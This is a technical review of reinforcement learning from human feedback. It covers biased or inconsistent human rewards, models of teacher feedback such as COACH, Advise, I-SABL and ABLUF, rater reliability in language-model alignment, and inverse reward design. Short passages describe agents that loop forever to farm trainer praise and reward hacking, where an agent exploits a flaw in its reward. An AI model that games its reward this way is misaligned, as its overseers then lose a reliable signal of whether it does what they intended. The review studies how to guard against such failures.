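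The environmental reward, which here penalized abnormal brain signals and strong stimulation, could also fill the gaps, but it was a poor guide to the human score. Across the six policies each patient tried, the correlation between the two returns ranged from −0.28 to −0.60. Gao and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the environmental reward consisting only of penalties. That explanation works only if they entered the penalties as positive amounts, since a correlation does not depend on whether the numbers are above or below zero. Chance could also explain these correlations, since with six policies it becomes an unlikely explanation only when a correlation exceeds about 0.81 in size.

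The second experiment used five years of records from a tutoring system and 1,288 students. The environmental reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, including whenever the system displayed the solution. The "human return" was the improvement between two exams, which measures learning rather than opinion. The correlation between the two was positive but did not exceed 0.19 in any year.

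Gao and colleagues reconstruct a reward for every step. A neural network proposes rewards whose discounted sum matches the final score, with similar rewards for similar situations, and an existing evaluation method then uses them as if they were observed. On the tutoring data, this reduced the average error of importance sampling from 0.77 to 0.57 compared with placing the whole score at the end. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of four policies rose from 0.40 to 0.80. However, choosing the top-ranked policy did not give a better result, and its average shortfall from the best policy was 0.41, compared with 0.36 without reconstruction. The method assumes that a final score is a sum of hidden step-by-step judgments. The patients never reported these judgments, so nobody can check the reconstructed values directly.

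### Errors average to zero

Random errors in a teacher's ratings average out with enough data. But if the teacher is consistently too generous, the lower bound that high-confidence policy improvement calculates is too high.

In the cake experiment, 69.8% of rewards were positive on average. Most participants gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot behaved correctly, so the robot's improvement during training, which Thomaz and colleagues first suspected was the cause, does not fully explain the pattern. Some participants said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on criticism because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it.

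In a later experiment, people could also direct a reward at the robot itself, and the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable Robots*. This suggests that some of the extra praise had been encouragement, which is weak evidence of whether the last action was right.

When episodes vary in length, extra praise at every step can also change which policy is best. MacGlashan and colleagues note that agents trained to maximise human feedback often fall into loops that keep earning reward. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, and the episode ends at the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent two steps away earns 1.9 by going straight there, but about 2.9 by stepping forward and back forever.

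*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) makes the stronger assumption that the teacher never errs. Its algorithm, SABRE, uses yes-or-no labels that a person supplies between episodes to learn which actions are safe. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that must not fall down a staircase or run over electrical cords.

SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. The robot may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe. Within these limits, SABRE trains the robot to reach states where the rules disagree, and then requests labels for those states. Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training and that, with high probability, it learns a nearly optimal safe policy. The proof requires every label to be correct and the true rule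 to be among the candidates. The designer must also know one policy that is always safe, such as not moving.

A single wrong label can undo this guarantee. Suppose each candidate rule sets a minimum distance from the stairs, and the true minimum is 30 cm. The owner correctly labels 50 cm as safe and 10 cm as unsafe, then mistakenly labels 15 cm as safe. Every remaining rule now has a minimum of 15 cm or less. Because these rules all classify 20 cm as safe, the robot may move there, where it could fall, and SABRE will not request a label for that distance.

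### Reward does not depend on the current policy or on time

All the methods assume that the same action in the same state has the same expected reward, whatever policy the agent is following. This assumption lets them use records of the baseline to evaluate a new policy.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the assumption on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square on a grid without crossing green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

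The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. Each participant saw one of the three behaviours twice. In the third episode, every dog took the "alright" route. Participants were therefore rating an identical first step, and only the dog's history differed:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
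| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step when the dog had previously been bad and to punish it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed clearly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not say how many people took part, and the result covers one step of one task. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed reward for each state and action.

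The Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) algorithm treats human feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over following the current policy.

Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −1. The best action's advantage falls towards 0 as the agent adopts it, which would explain why a trainer stops praising behaviour the agent has already learned.

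After feedback f, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

where η is the step size and ∇π(a|s) is the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the action. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The division by π(a|s) corrects for the fact that the agent takes common actions more often and so receives more feedback on them. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it.

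The dog experiment only partly supports this interpretation. If a dog always takes the "alright" route, that route has an advantage of exactly 0, but participants gave it a mean rating of −18.3. The rating should also have been lowest after good behaviour, but it was not. Perhaps participants compared the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before, or lost patience with a dog that ignored them.

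MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward function, learned three of the five. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to give feedback that suited COACH. COACH also has no safeguard against weak evidence, so a mistaken rating changes the policy as much as a correct one of the same size.

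If feedback is an advantage, an acceptance test has to treat it differently from reward. The average advantage of a policy's own actions is always 0, because the policy is compared with itself. An agent that always takes the action worth 1 and an agent that always takes the action worth 3 would both receive an average rating of 0, so a live comparison of their ratings would find no difference. Old records are more useful. In a one-step task, if a teacher rated the baseline's actions relative to the baseline, the weighted average of those ratings for a new policy estimates its improvement over the baseline. The designer should then compare that average with 0 instead of with the baseline's return. But ratings from several rounds of updates cannot go into the same average, because the teacher was comparing against a different policy in each round.

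People also change how they give feedback over time. Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session and averaged 0.77 overall. They had expected it to fall as participants got used to the task, but it apparently rose because participants realised their feedback was working. Many participants also tried the object rewards at first and then stopped using them. Other studies cited by MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers gave less feedback as learning went on, perhaps because they were tired or because the agent needed less correction. A designer therefore can't assume a steady decline and adjust for it.

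### Missing rewards carry no information

SPIBB averages the rewards that are in the data, and high-confidence policy improvement averages the returns that are. Both calculations are still correct when some values are missing, as long as whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. A software error interrupted four participants in the cake experiment, and gaps of that kind are probably harmless.

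Gaps that a teacher chooses to leave are different because they can depend on what the robot did. A trainer may stop criticizing bad actions because they believe the robot is ignoring criticism, or stop praising good actions once the robot has learned them. Silence may also reflect how confident the robot appears. MacQuarrie describes an experiment in which the robot looked at objects for longer when it was less certain what to do. Participants gave it more guidance when it seemed uncertain than when it seemed certain.

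Suppose an action deserves +1 in 60 cases out of 100 and −1 in the other 40, for a true average of 0.2. If the trainer gives all the praise but only half of the criticism, the recorded rewards are 60 positive and 20 negative, with an average of 0.5. With 100 times as many cases, the average would still be about 0.5. To correct this error, the learning system needs a model of when the trainer stays silent, which later methods include.

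### All rewards are on one scale

Averaging rewards makes sense only if a given number means the same thing each time. In the dog experiment, people who had seen the same behaviour gave ratings with a standard deviation of more than 20 points. Some may have disagreed about the step, while others may have agreed but used the slider differently.

A difference in rating habits can look like a difference between policies. Suppose two patients notice no difference between the old and new policies, but one rates every session 8 and the other rates every session 5. If the first patient supplies 80% of the ratings for the new policy and 20% of those for the old one, the new policy averages 7.4 and the old one 5.6, although nothing has improved. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in the brain-stimulation experiment by evaluating the policies separately for each patient.

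Even one trainer may not give rewards on a consistent scale. MacGlashan and colleagues first used TAMER to teach their robot to stay still when it saw a ball. They gave many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added into one large signal. They then taught the robot to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until moving forward had the higher value, and the robot moved forward. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

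### More data narrows the error around the right value

A confidence bound becomes tighter as the sample grows, whether or not the teacher's average rating is right.

In the earlier acceptance decision, the baseline's expected return was 0.50, and the new policy's weighted returns had a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If these returns come from a teacher who overrates the new policy by 0.10 and rates the baseline correctly, the new policy's true value is 0.46, which is worse than the baseline's. This can happen even if the baseline generated all the records, because the new policy may favour the actions that the teacher overrates, and importance sampling then gives those actions more weight.

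The next table shows the test's result when the observed mean is 0.56. The last column gives the probability that the test accepts this policy on a new set of samples, assuming roughly normal returns.

| Number of ratings | 95% lower bound | Decision | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.483 | Keep the baseline | About 35% |
| 100 | 0.527 | Accept the new policy | About 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.557 | Accept the new policy | Almost 100% |

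The designer has asked for an error rate of at most 5%. With 20 ratings, the test gives the right result, but only because there is too little data to detect the apparent improvement. With 10,000, it accepts the worse policy almost every time, with a bound so far above 0.50 that the decision looks safe. The calculation correctly estimates the teacher's average rating, but that average wrongly favors the worse policy.

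An error that affects both policies equally would do no harm, provided that the same teacher's ratings also supply the baseline's score. If the teacher overrates both by 0.10, the difference between them is

(0.46 + 0.10) − (0.50 + 0.10) = −0.04

which is the true difference. The test would compare 0.56 with 0.60 and keep the baseline. If the designer instead uses a baseline score of 0.50 from a more accurate source, the error no longer cancels and the worse policy passes. It therefore helps to have the same people rate both policies under the same conditions. This cannot remove errors that favour one policy, such as those of a teacher who is impressed by any improvement on the agent's recent behaviour.

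Robust baseline regret takes the reward function as known, so it depends on all six assumptions if that function comes from a person's ratings. The other methods depend on them as follows:

| Assumption | Methods that need it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward arrives whenever the agent acts | SPIBB; to a lesser extent, conservative policy iteration and trust region policy optimization | Praise for future actions, slow reactions, one rating for a whole session |
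| Errors average to zero | High-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB; SABRE allows no errors at all | Praise meant as encouragement, a wrong safety label |
| Reward does not depend on the current policy or on time | All, especially those that reuse old records | Ratings relative to the agent's earlier behaviour, changes in how often people respond |
| Missing rewards carry no information | High-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB | Silence about learned actions, criticism that a trainer has given up on |
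| All rewards are on one scale | High-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB | Generous and strict raters, repeated praise that adds up |
| More data narrows the error around the right value | High-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB | A teacher who overrates only one of the policies |

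## Modelling feedback as noisy evidence about the best action, from 2013

Many of the problems with human rewards arise because the agent adds up or averages a teacher's feedback as if it were a measurement. From 2013, researchers began treating each piece of feedback as evidence about which action the teacher considers best. Because this evidence can be misleading, each of these methods relies on a model of how the teacher gives feedback.

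### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), introduced an algorithm called Advise for agents that learn from a teacher and from an ordinary environmental reward at the same time. The teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C, the teacher's consistency. If an action has d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is

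C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

For d = 2, this is 0.94 if C = 0.8 and 0.60 if C = 0.55. A teacher with a consistency of 0.55 would have to give 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 0.94.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the action is assumed to have a 50% chance of being optimal before any labels arrive. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label have a probability proportional to C³(1 − C) if the action is optimal, and to (1 − C)³C if it is not. Dividing both by C(1 − C) leaves C² and (1 − C)², the same as for two "right" labels alone.

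Advise also assumes that the teacher has one best action in mind for each state, so a "right" label for one action lowers the probability of the others. Each action's probability is then proportional to (C / (1 − C))^d. Suppose C = 0.8 and the first of three actions has two "right" labels, while the others have none. The weights are 16, 1 and 1, so the first action's probability is 0.89.

The agent's experience of the environmental reward also gives each action a probability of being best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so they add to 1. If experience gives the three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the combined probabilities are 0.80, 0.125 and 0.075, and these become the agent's policy.

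Without labels, the agent relies entirely on its own experience. Each additional "right" label shifts the policy further, so the size of the change depends on the evidence, unlike the fixed limit in trust region policy optimization. It also depends on the value of C that the designer enters. If the teacher's true consistency is 0.55, two "right" labels justify weights of only about 1.5, 1 and 1, and the first action should have a combined probability of 0.27 instead of 0.80.

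Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using programmed teachers. They compared it with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards. The scores below are the total reward gained over 300 episodes compared with learning without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible total:

| Labels | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: best other method | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: best other method |
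|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| After every action, 55% correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| After a tenth of actions, always correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Advise had the best score in six of the eight cases and never did much worse than learning without a teacher. The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it used the correct value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels.

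In a separate test, Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the wrong C for a teacher whose labels were 80% correct. With C set to 0.55, the labels barely helped. With C set to 1, the agent learned faster than with the true value, even though a single "right" label then counts as proof. New labels kept arriving in these games and could correct earlier mistakes. The researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

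Advise counts labels separately for each state, so it needs states that recur. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalizes between similar states. In simulations, their method on average matched or outperformed the methods they compared it with.

### What a teacher's silence means

Advise learns nothing from an action that receives no label. But many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing when the dog gets it wrong, so the absence of a treat is evidence of a mistake. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) includes such habits in its model of the teacher.

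In their model, a teacher first judges whether the action was correct and makes a mistake with probability e. She then stays silent with probability q₊ if she thinks the action was correct, and with probability q₋ if she thinks it was wrong. Otherwise she gives praise or criticism to match her judgment. The probability of silence is therefore

after a correct action: (1 − e)q₊ + e·q₋

after a wrong action: e·q₊ + (1 − e)q₋

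Suppose e = 0.1 and the teacher mainly uses praise, with q₊ = 0.1 and q₋ = 0.9. She is silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones. If an action is equally likely to be correct or wrong, one silence lowers the probability that it is correct from 50% to 18%. If the teacher mainly uses criticism and the two silence rates are reversed, one silence raises that probability to 82%. If the rates are equal, silence doesn't change the probability.

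Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) applies this model. It starts with the same probability for every action, updates the probabilities after each response or silence, and takes the action most likely to be correct. The designer has to specify the silence rates in advance, and a wrong choice can make the agent treat silence as evidence that an action is wrong when it suggests the action is correct, or the reverse.

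A second version, I-SABL, infers the rates during training. If praise has already shown which actions are correct in some states, the agent can check how often the teacher was silent after them. I-SABL does this with expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating a choice that depends on them. Here the hidden quantities are the silence rates, and the choice is the correct action in each state. The algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

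w₁ · (praises − criticisms) + w₂ · silences

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that it calculates from all the feedback so far. The weight on silences is positive for a teacher who tends to be silent after correct actions and negative for one who tends to be silent after wrong ones.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with volunteers, who taught a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. The rats came from 12 places, and the dog could run in four directions. In the first study, the dog learned the right direction for all 12 places in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numerical reward. SABL used equal silence rates in this study, which made it ignore silence, so its advantage can't have come from interpreting silence. It may have done better because it counted only the last response to each action, which let people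 correct a mistake, while the other algorithms added all the responses together.

Interpreting silence helped in the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums. I-SABL learned all 12 directions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Both studies excluded volunteers who gave up before completing a session, which left 71 of 126 in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second.

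Silence rates differ widely between groups of people. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports that trainers in the volunteer studies relied mainly on praise in 125 of 227 sessions, used both praise and criticism in 93, relied mainly on criticism in 6, and rarely responded in 3. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 86% of 519 sessions used both praise and criticism. A designer who sets the silence rates from one group could therefore misinterpret feedback from another.

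### Praise for actions that are nearly right

I-SABL still treats every action except the best one as equally wrong. If someone's favourite brightness for a reading lamp is 55%, they will probably also approve of 44%, but I-SABL can only treat that approval as a mistake. In the model He and colleagues proposed in 2020, praise instead becomes gradually less likely as the action gets further from the teacher's preferred one.

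The model numbers the possible actions along a line. If a is the agent's action and a* is the teacher's preferred action in that state, then

g = exp(−(a − a*)² / (2σ²))

P(praise) = μ₊ · g

P(criticism) = μ₋ · (1 − (1 − ε)g)

and silence has the remaining probability. The value of g is 1 at the preferred action and falls towards 0 with distance, following the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The largest possible chance of praise is μ₊, and the chance of criticism approaches μ₋ for actions far from the preferred one. The small constant ε means that even the preferred action sometimes receives criticism.

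With σ = 1, μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, the probabilities are:

| Steps from the preferred action | Praise | Criticism | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The value of σ describes how particular the teacher is. An action one step away almost never receives praise if σ is 0.1, much as I-SABL assumes, but receives it 85% of the time if σ is 3.

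In this example, silence becomes more likely with distance, so it is weak evidence against an action. If a teacher criticizes bad actions more often than she praises good ones, silence can instead become less likely with distance. The formulas do not allow silence to be most likely at a middling distance, which is a limitation if people stay silent about actions that seem neither good nor bad.

### How ABLUF learns

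He and colleagues call their algorithm Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback (ABLUF). It has to estimate the preferred action in every state as well as μ₊, μ₋ and σ. Ordinary expectation-maximization would average over all possible values of the last three, but σ has no upper limit and the calculation is intractable. ABLUF therefore estimates σ separately. After each response, it updates its estimates in two steps:

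1. It keeps σ fixed and uses expectation-maximization to update the preferred actions. It averages over the possible values of μ₊ and μ₋, giving more weight to those that fit the recorded feedback, and picks the action that best explains the feedback in each state. It repeats this until the choices stop changing.
2. It keeps the preferred actions fixed and improves σ by gradient descent, which changes a number a little in the direction that reduces an error.

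The error in the second step is the difference between the model's predictions and how often the teacher gave each response. Suppose a teacher praises the preferred action 90% of the time and the action next to it 50% of the time, a ratio of 0.56. In the model, μ₊ cancels out of this ratio and leaves g, which equals 0.56 at a distance of one step when σ is about 0.92. ABLUF moves σ towards this value without knowing μ₊.

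All states share the same μ₊, μ₋ and σ, so what the agent learns about a teacher's habits in one state helps it interpret her feedback in the others.

### Two experiments with 40 people each

In the first experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of the screen's four edges and moved at random to one of six points along that edge, with some points more likely than others. The dog also chose a point, and was more likely to catch the rat the closer it was. Because the rat's position was random, the best choice sometimes failed and a worse one sometimes succeeded.

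Each person trained the dog with ABLUF, with I-SABL and with an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB keeps an average score for each action and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Here, praise counted as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. People could give up to 15 responses for each edge and could stop earlier if satisfied. ABLUF needed the fewest steps, caught the most rats per step and came closest to the best policy, and all three differences were statistically significant.

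The second experiment took place in a room with a remote-controlled light bulb. The algorithms had to find which of ten brightness levels each of 40 students preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. The students also tried choosing the level directly. They could take as many steps as they wanted, and before finishing they kept the chosen level for a minute to make sure they liked it.

| Method | Steps per state | Discomfort per state |
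|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Direct choice | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| UCB | 14.72 | 40.48 |

Discomfort is the sum of the squared differences between each level the student experienced and the level they settled on. ABLUF was significantly better than the other methods on both measures. Surprisingly, ABLUF took fewer steps than letting students choose for themselves. He and colleagues explain that students had to compare similar levels to find their favourite, and often made large changes, such as switching from a very bright level to a very dark one.

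The experiment cannot show whether ABLUF found each student's true favourite, because the researchers defined the favourite as the level at which the student stopped. A student who settled for an acceptable level would count as a quick success. ABLUF also uses the order of the light levels, while UCB and I-SABL treat them as ten unrelated options. UCB normally tries every option once before repeating any, which alone takes ten steps.

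In simulations, He and colleagues compared ABLUF, which estimates σ, with versions that fixed σ at 0.1, 1 or 3. The simulated teachers had a true σ of 1, and only the version fixed at 1 did better than ABLUF. With nine actions and only 15 steps per state, ABLUF did not collect enough feedback to estimate σ accurately. Its estimate was also poor in the simplest task, which had two states and three actions, but the agent still found the best actions.

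He and colleagues also tested simulated teachers whose feedback did not fit their model. These teachers gave praise, criticism and silence with random probabilities. The only condition was that the best action was the most likely to receive praise and the least likely to receive criticism. ABLUF still did better than I-SABL and UCB. They call this the worst case, but the condition excludes teachers who consistently prefer the wrong action. The teachers' probabilities also stayed the same throughout, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, and based their COACH algorithm on that finding.

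### From a best guess to a policy update

ABLUF models uncertain feedback but acts on its single best estimate of the preferred action. Suppose the dog tries the third of six points once and receives praise. If every point was equally likely to be the favourite beforehand, the settings in the earlier table now give the third point a 40% chance of being the favourite and each of its two neighbours a 24% chance. ABLUF then chooses the third point every time, as it would if the dog had been praised there a hundred times.

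If the fourth point were a trusted baseline, a cautious designer might first ask how likely the third point is to improve on it. After one praise, the third point has a 70% chance of being closer to the favourite than the fourth is. Reaching 95% would take six praises in a row. ABLUF has no such requirement, and it has no baseline because it starts from a random policy.

A mistaken criticism can have an even larger effect. In the same example, criticism is 40 times as likely one step from the favourite as at the favourite, while praise is only 1.65 times as likely at the favourite as one step away. One accidental criticism therefore outweighs seven praises, and the agent moves to a neighbouring point. This matters little with a light bulb, because the person can correct the change at once, but a robot holding a hot drink could spill it before the person can correct it.

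The teacher model assigns a probability to every possible favourite, which is enough information for a more cautious rule, but ABLUF doesn't use these probabilities to limit how much the policy changes. Other methods keep a distribution over possible reward functions for this purpose.

### Teachers with different reliability

Advise needs to know the teacher's consistency, C, in advance and uses the same value for every label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to several teachers and estimates each one's consistency during training.

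A label's influence depends on the logarithm of C / (1 − C). One label from a teacher with C = 0.9 counts about as much as five from a teacher with C = 0.6. If C is below 0.5, the teacher is wrong more often than right, and the agent should treat each label as evidence for the opposite. Two "right" labels from a teacher with C = 0.3 reduce the probability that an action is optimal from 0.5 to 0.16.

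The agent does not know which labels are correct, so it estimates the teachers' consistency and the best actions together. A teacher's estimated consistency rises when their labels agree with the other teachers' labels and with the agent's experience of the environmental reward. Erskine and colleagues trace the idea to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating observers' error rates. Their version keeps a probability distribution for each teacher's consistency instead of a single value, so the estimate remains uncertain for a teacher who has given only a few labels.

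They first tested the estimates on Pac-Man, with simulated teachers whose true consistency was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when that was wrong. An agent that estimated the consistency did well in all four cases, though slightly worse than one given the true value.

In a further test, the agent used insulin to control the blood glucose of three simulated people with type 1 diabetes. Four simulated teachers gave feedback with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. During training, the simulated adult's glucose was in the healthy range 60.6% of the time without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6% when the agent asked about the actions it was most uncertain about. The other two simulated patients showed the same pattern.

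In all these tests, the simulated teachers made their mistakes independently, but real teachers may share a misconception. If two of three teachers do, their agreement can make them look reliable and the third look unreliable. The environmental reward can correct this, but many systems that learn from human feedback do not have one.

### Reliability that depends on the situation

The same person can give good advice about one part of a task and bad advice about another. Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), studied people who tell a robot which action to take next. Their algorithm, LUNAA, estimates how far to trust the advice separately for each state, using three signals:

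- how consistently the person gives the same advice there
- how good the results have been after that advice
- whether the person seems hesitant, judging by response time and facial movements

Trust is the lowest of the three scores, so one low score is enough to reduce it. The consistency score, for example, is 0.6 if someone gave the same advice in 8 of the last 10 cases, and 0 if they gave it in only 5.

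Scherf and colleagues tested this with 28 people who helped a robot sort objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could measure. In one task, however, the objects and boxes had matching colours, so many people assumed colour was the rule. They often gave wrong advice about where to put the objects but mostly good advice about how to pick them up. Using the recorded advice, a version of LUNAA without the hesitation signal learned significantly faster than a method that gradually reduced its reliance on all advice equally.

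Hesitation indicated uncertainty only when people knew they were unsure. When people knew that weight mattered but had to sort unfamiliar objects, their median response time was 2.56 seconds, compared with 1.27 seconds for advice that did not involve sorting. When people sorted by colour and received no feedback on the results, they were often wrong but did not hesitate, taking 1.60 seconds compared with 1.81 seconds for other advice. Facial movements did not clearly separate confident from uncertain advice, and the researchers excluded seven participants whose beards interfered with the measurements.

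### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model can describe differences in reliability by giving each rater a separate rationality coefficient β. If two raters have the same true reward, and one prefers y to z 95% of the time and the other 73%, the first rater's β is about three times as high. The comparisons determine the ratios between the raters' β values but not their overall scale.

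Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, learn raters' competence and the rewards together. They connect the task to matrix sensing, the problem of reconstructing a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. Each row of the table is one rater's β multiplied by each option's reward. The rows are all multiples of one another, so the learner can fill in the table from relatively few comparisons. As with labels, the learner should trust a rater whose β is positive, ignore one whose β is near zero, and reverse the answers of one whose β is negative. The title of a 2026 paper on preferences from several experts, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, lists these three options.

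A low β may mean that the rater sees little difference between the options. Raters may also use the same rating scale differently, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that fitting a single reward model to everyone's feedback mixes these differences with the reward. Such a model can be accurate overall but predict individual raters badly.

*PEBS* estimates a separate adjustment for each rater and pulls it towards the group average, a technique called shrinkage. Shrinkage matters most for raters with little data. Suppose two raters both score responses 2 points higher than average, one over 5 ratings and the other over 135. If the method gives the group average the same weight as 15 ratings, it adjusts for only 0.5 points for the first rater and 1.8 for the second.

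Another difficulty is that each rater's β is the same in every context, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. A doctor might judge medical answers reliably but legal answers no better than chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore makes β a function of contextual information and estimates this function together with the reward.

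Estimating competence from behaviour alone is riskier. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with old comparisons from a rater of limited competence and then collects new ones. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two ways to estimate competence for this method. One finds the β that makes the data most probable. The other divides a constant by the entropy of the recorded actions, which measures how evenly they are spread. With four actions and a constant of 1, equal use of all four gives a β of about 0.7, while choosing one action 97% of the time and the others 1% each gives about 6. But entropy shows only how consistent someone is, so a person who always makes the same mistake would also get a high β.

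The method also has a parameter for how well the rater understands the environment. This parameter is hard to estimate from the data because the dataset reflects only one set of beliefs, which isn't enough to estimate how much such beliefs usually differ from the truth. In experiments, the method still worked when the designers set this parameter incorrectly.

### Using reliability to change the policy

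*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates raters' reliability and the true preferences together from conflicting judgments, then gives the more reliable judgments more weight when it trains a language model. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but weighting alone does not limit how far the model can move if the weighted judgments all push it in the same wrong direction.

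*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* calculates confidence bounds for the reward that account for raters' differing expertise. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the highest estimated reward. The bounds are approximations that hold for large samples, and they rely on the assumed relationship between context and rater reliability being correct.

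## Keeping many possible rewards in play, from 2017

Several methods published from 2017 onwards keep many reward functions that fit the feedback and choose a policy that does acceptably under all or most of them. ABLUF instead acts on its single best guess about what the teacher wants.

### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and checks it on a training map where the only terrain is dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives in, because Alice never thought of lava and her function doesn't penalize it.

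Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence about the reward she intended. It assumes that she probably wrote a function that leads to good behaviour on the training map. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be a possible set of true weights, and let f be the average features of the behaviour that Alice's function produces on the training map. Then

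P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·f) / Z(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's function, and a high β means that Alice is good at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function she might have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count in f is 0 and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. If the robot starts with no information about whether lava is good or bad, it still has none afterwards, although it has learned that dirt is better than grass. A robot that took Alice's function literally would treat lava as harmless.

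Z(w) is hard to compute because each possible function requires solving a separate planning problem. One approximation is to find the behaviour that Alice's function produces on the training map and pretend that she demonstrated it β times. The robot can then use an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

To act, the robot samples several sets of weights and looks for the path with the highest worst-case reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava. In the harder tests, the robot had only 50 numerical measurements of each square and no lava detector. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used these measurements directly. All the methods did much worse when her reward used a classifier trained on the three familiar kinds of ground, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

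The same method helped with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. In this test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the training map but not for lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. Rewards based on either sensor fitted Alice's choice equally well, so the robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

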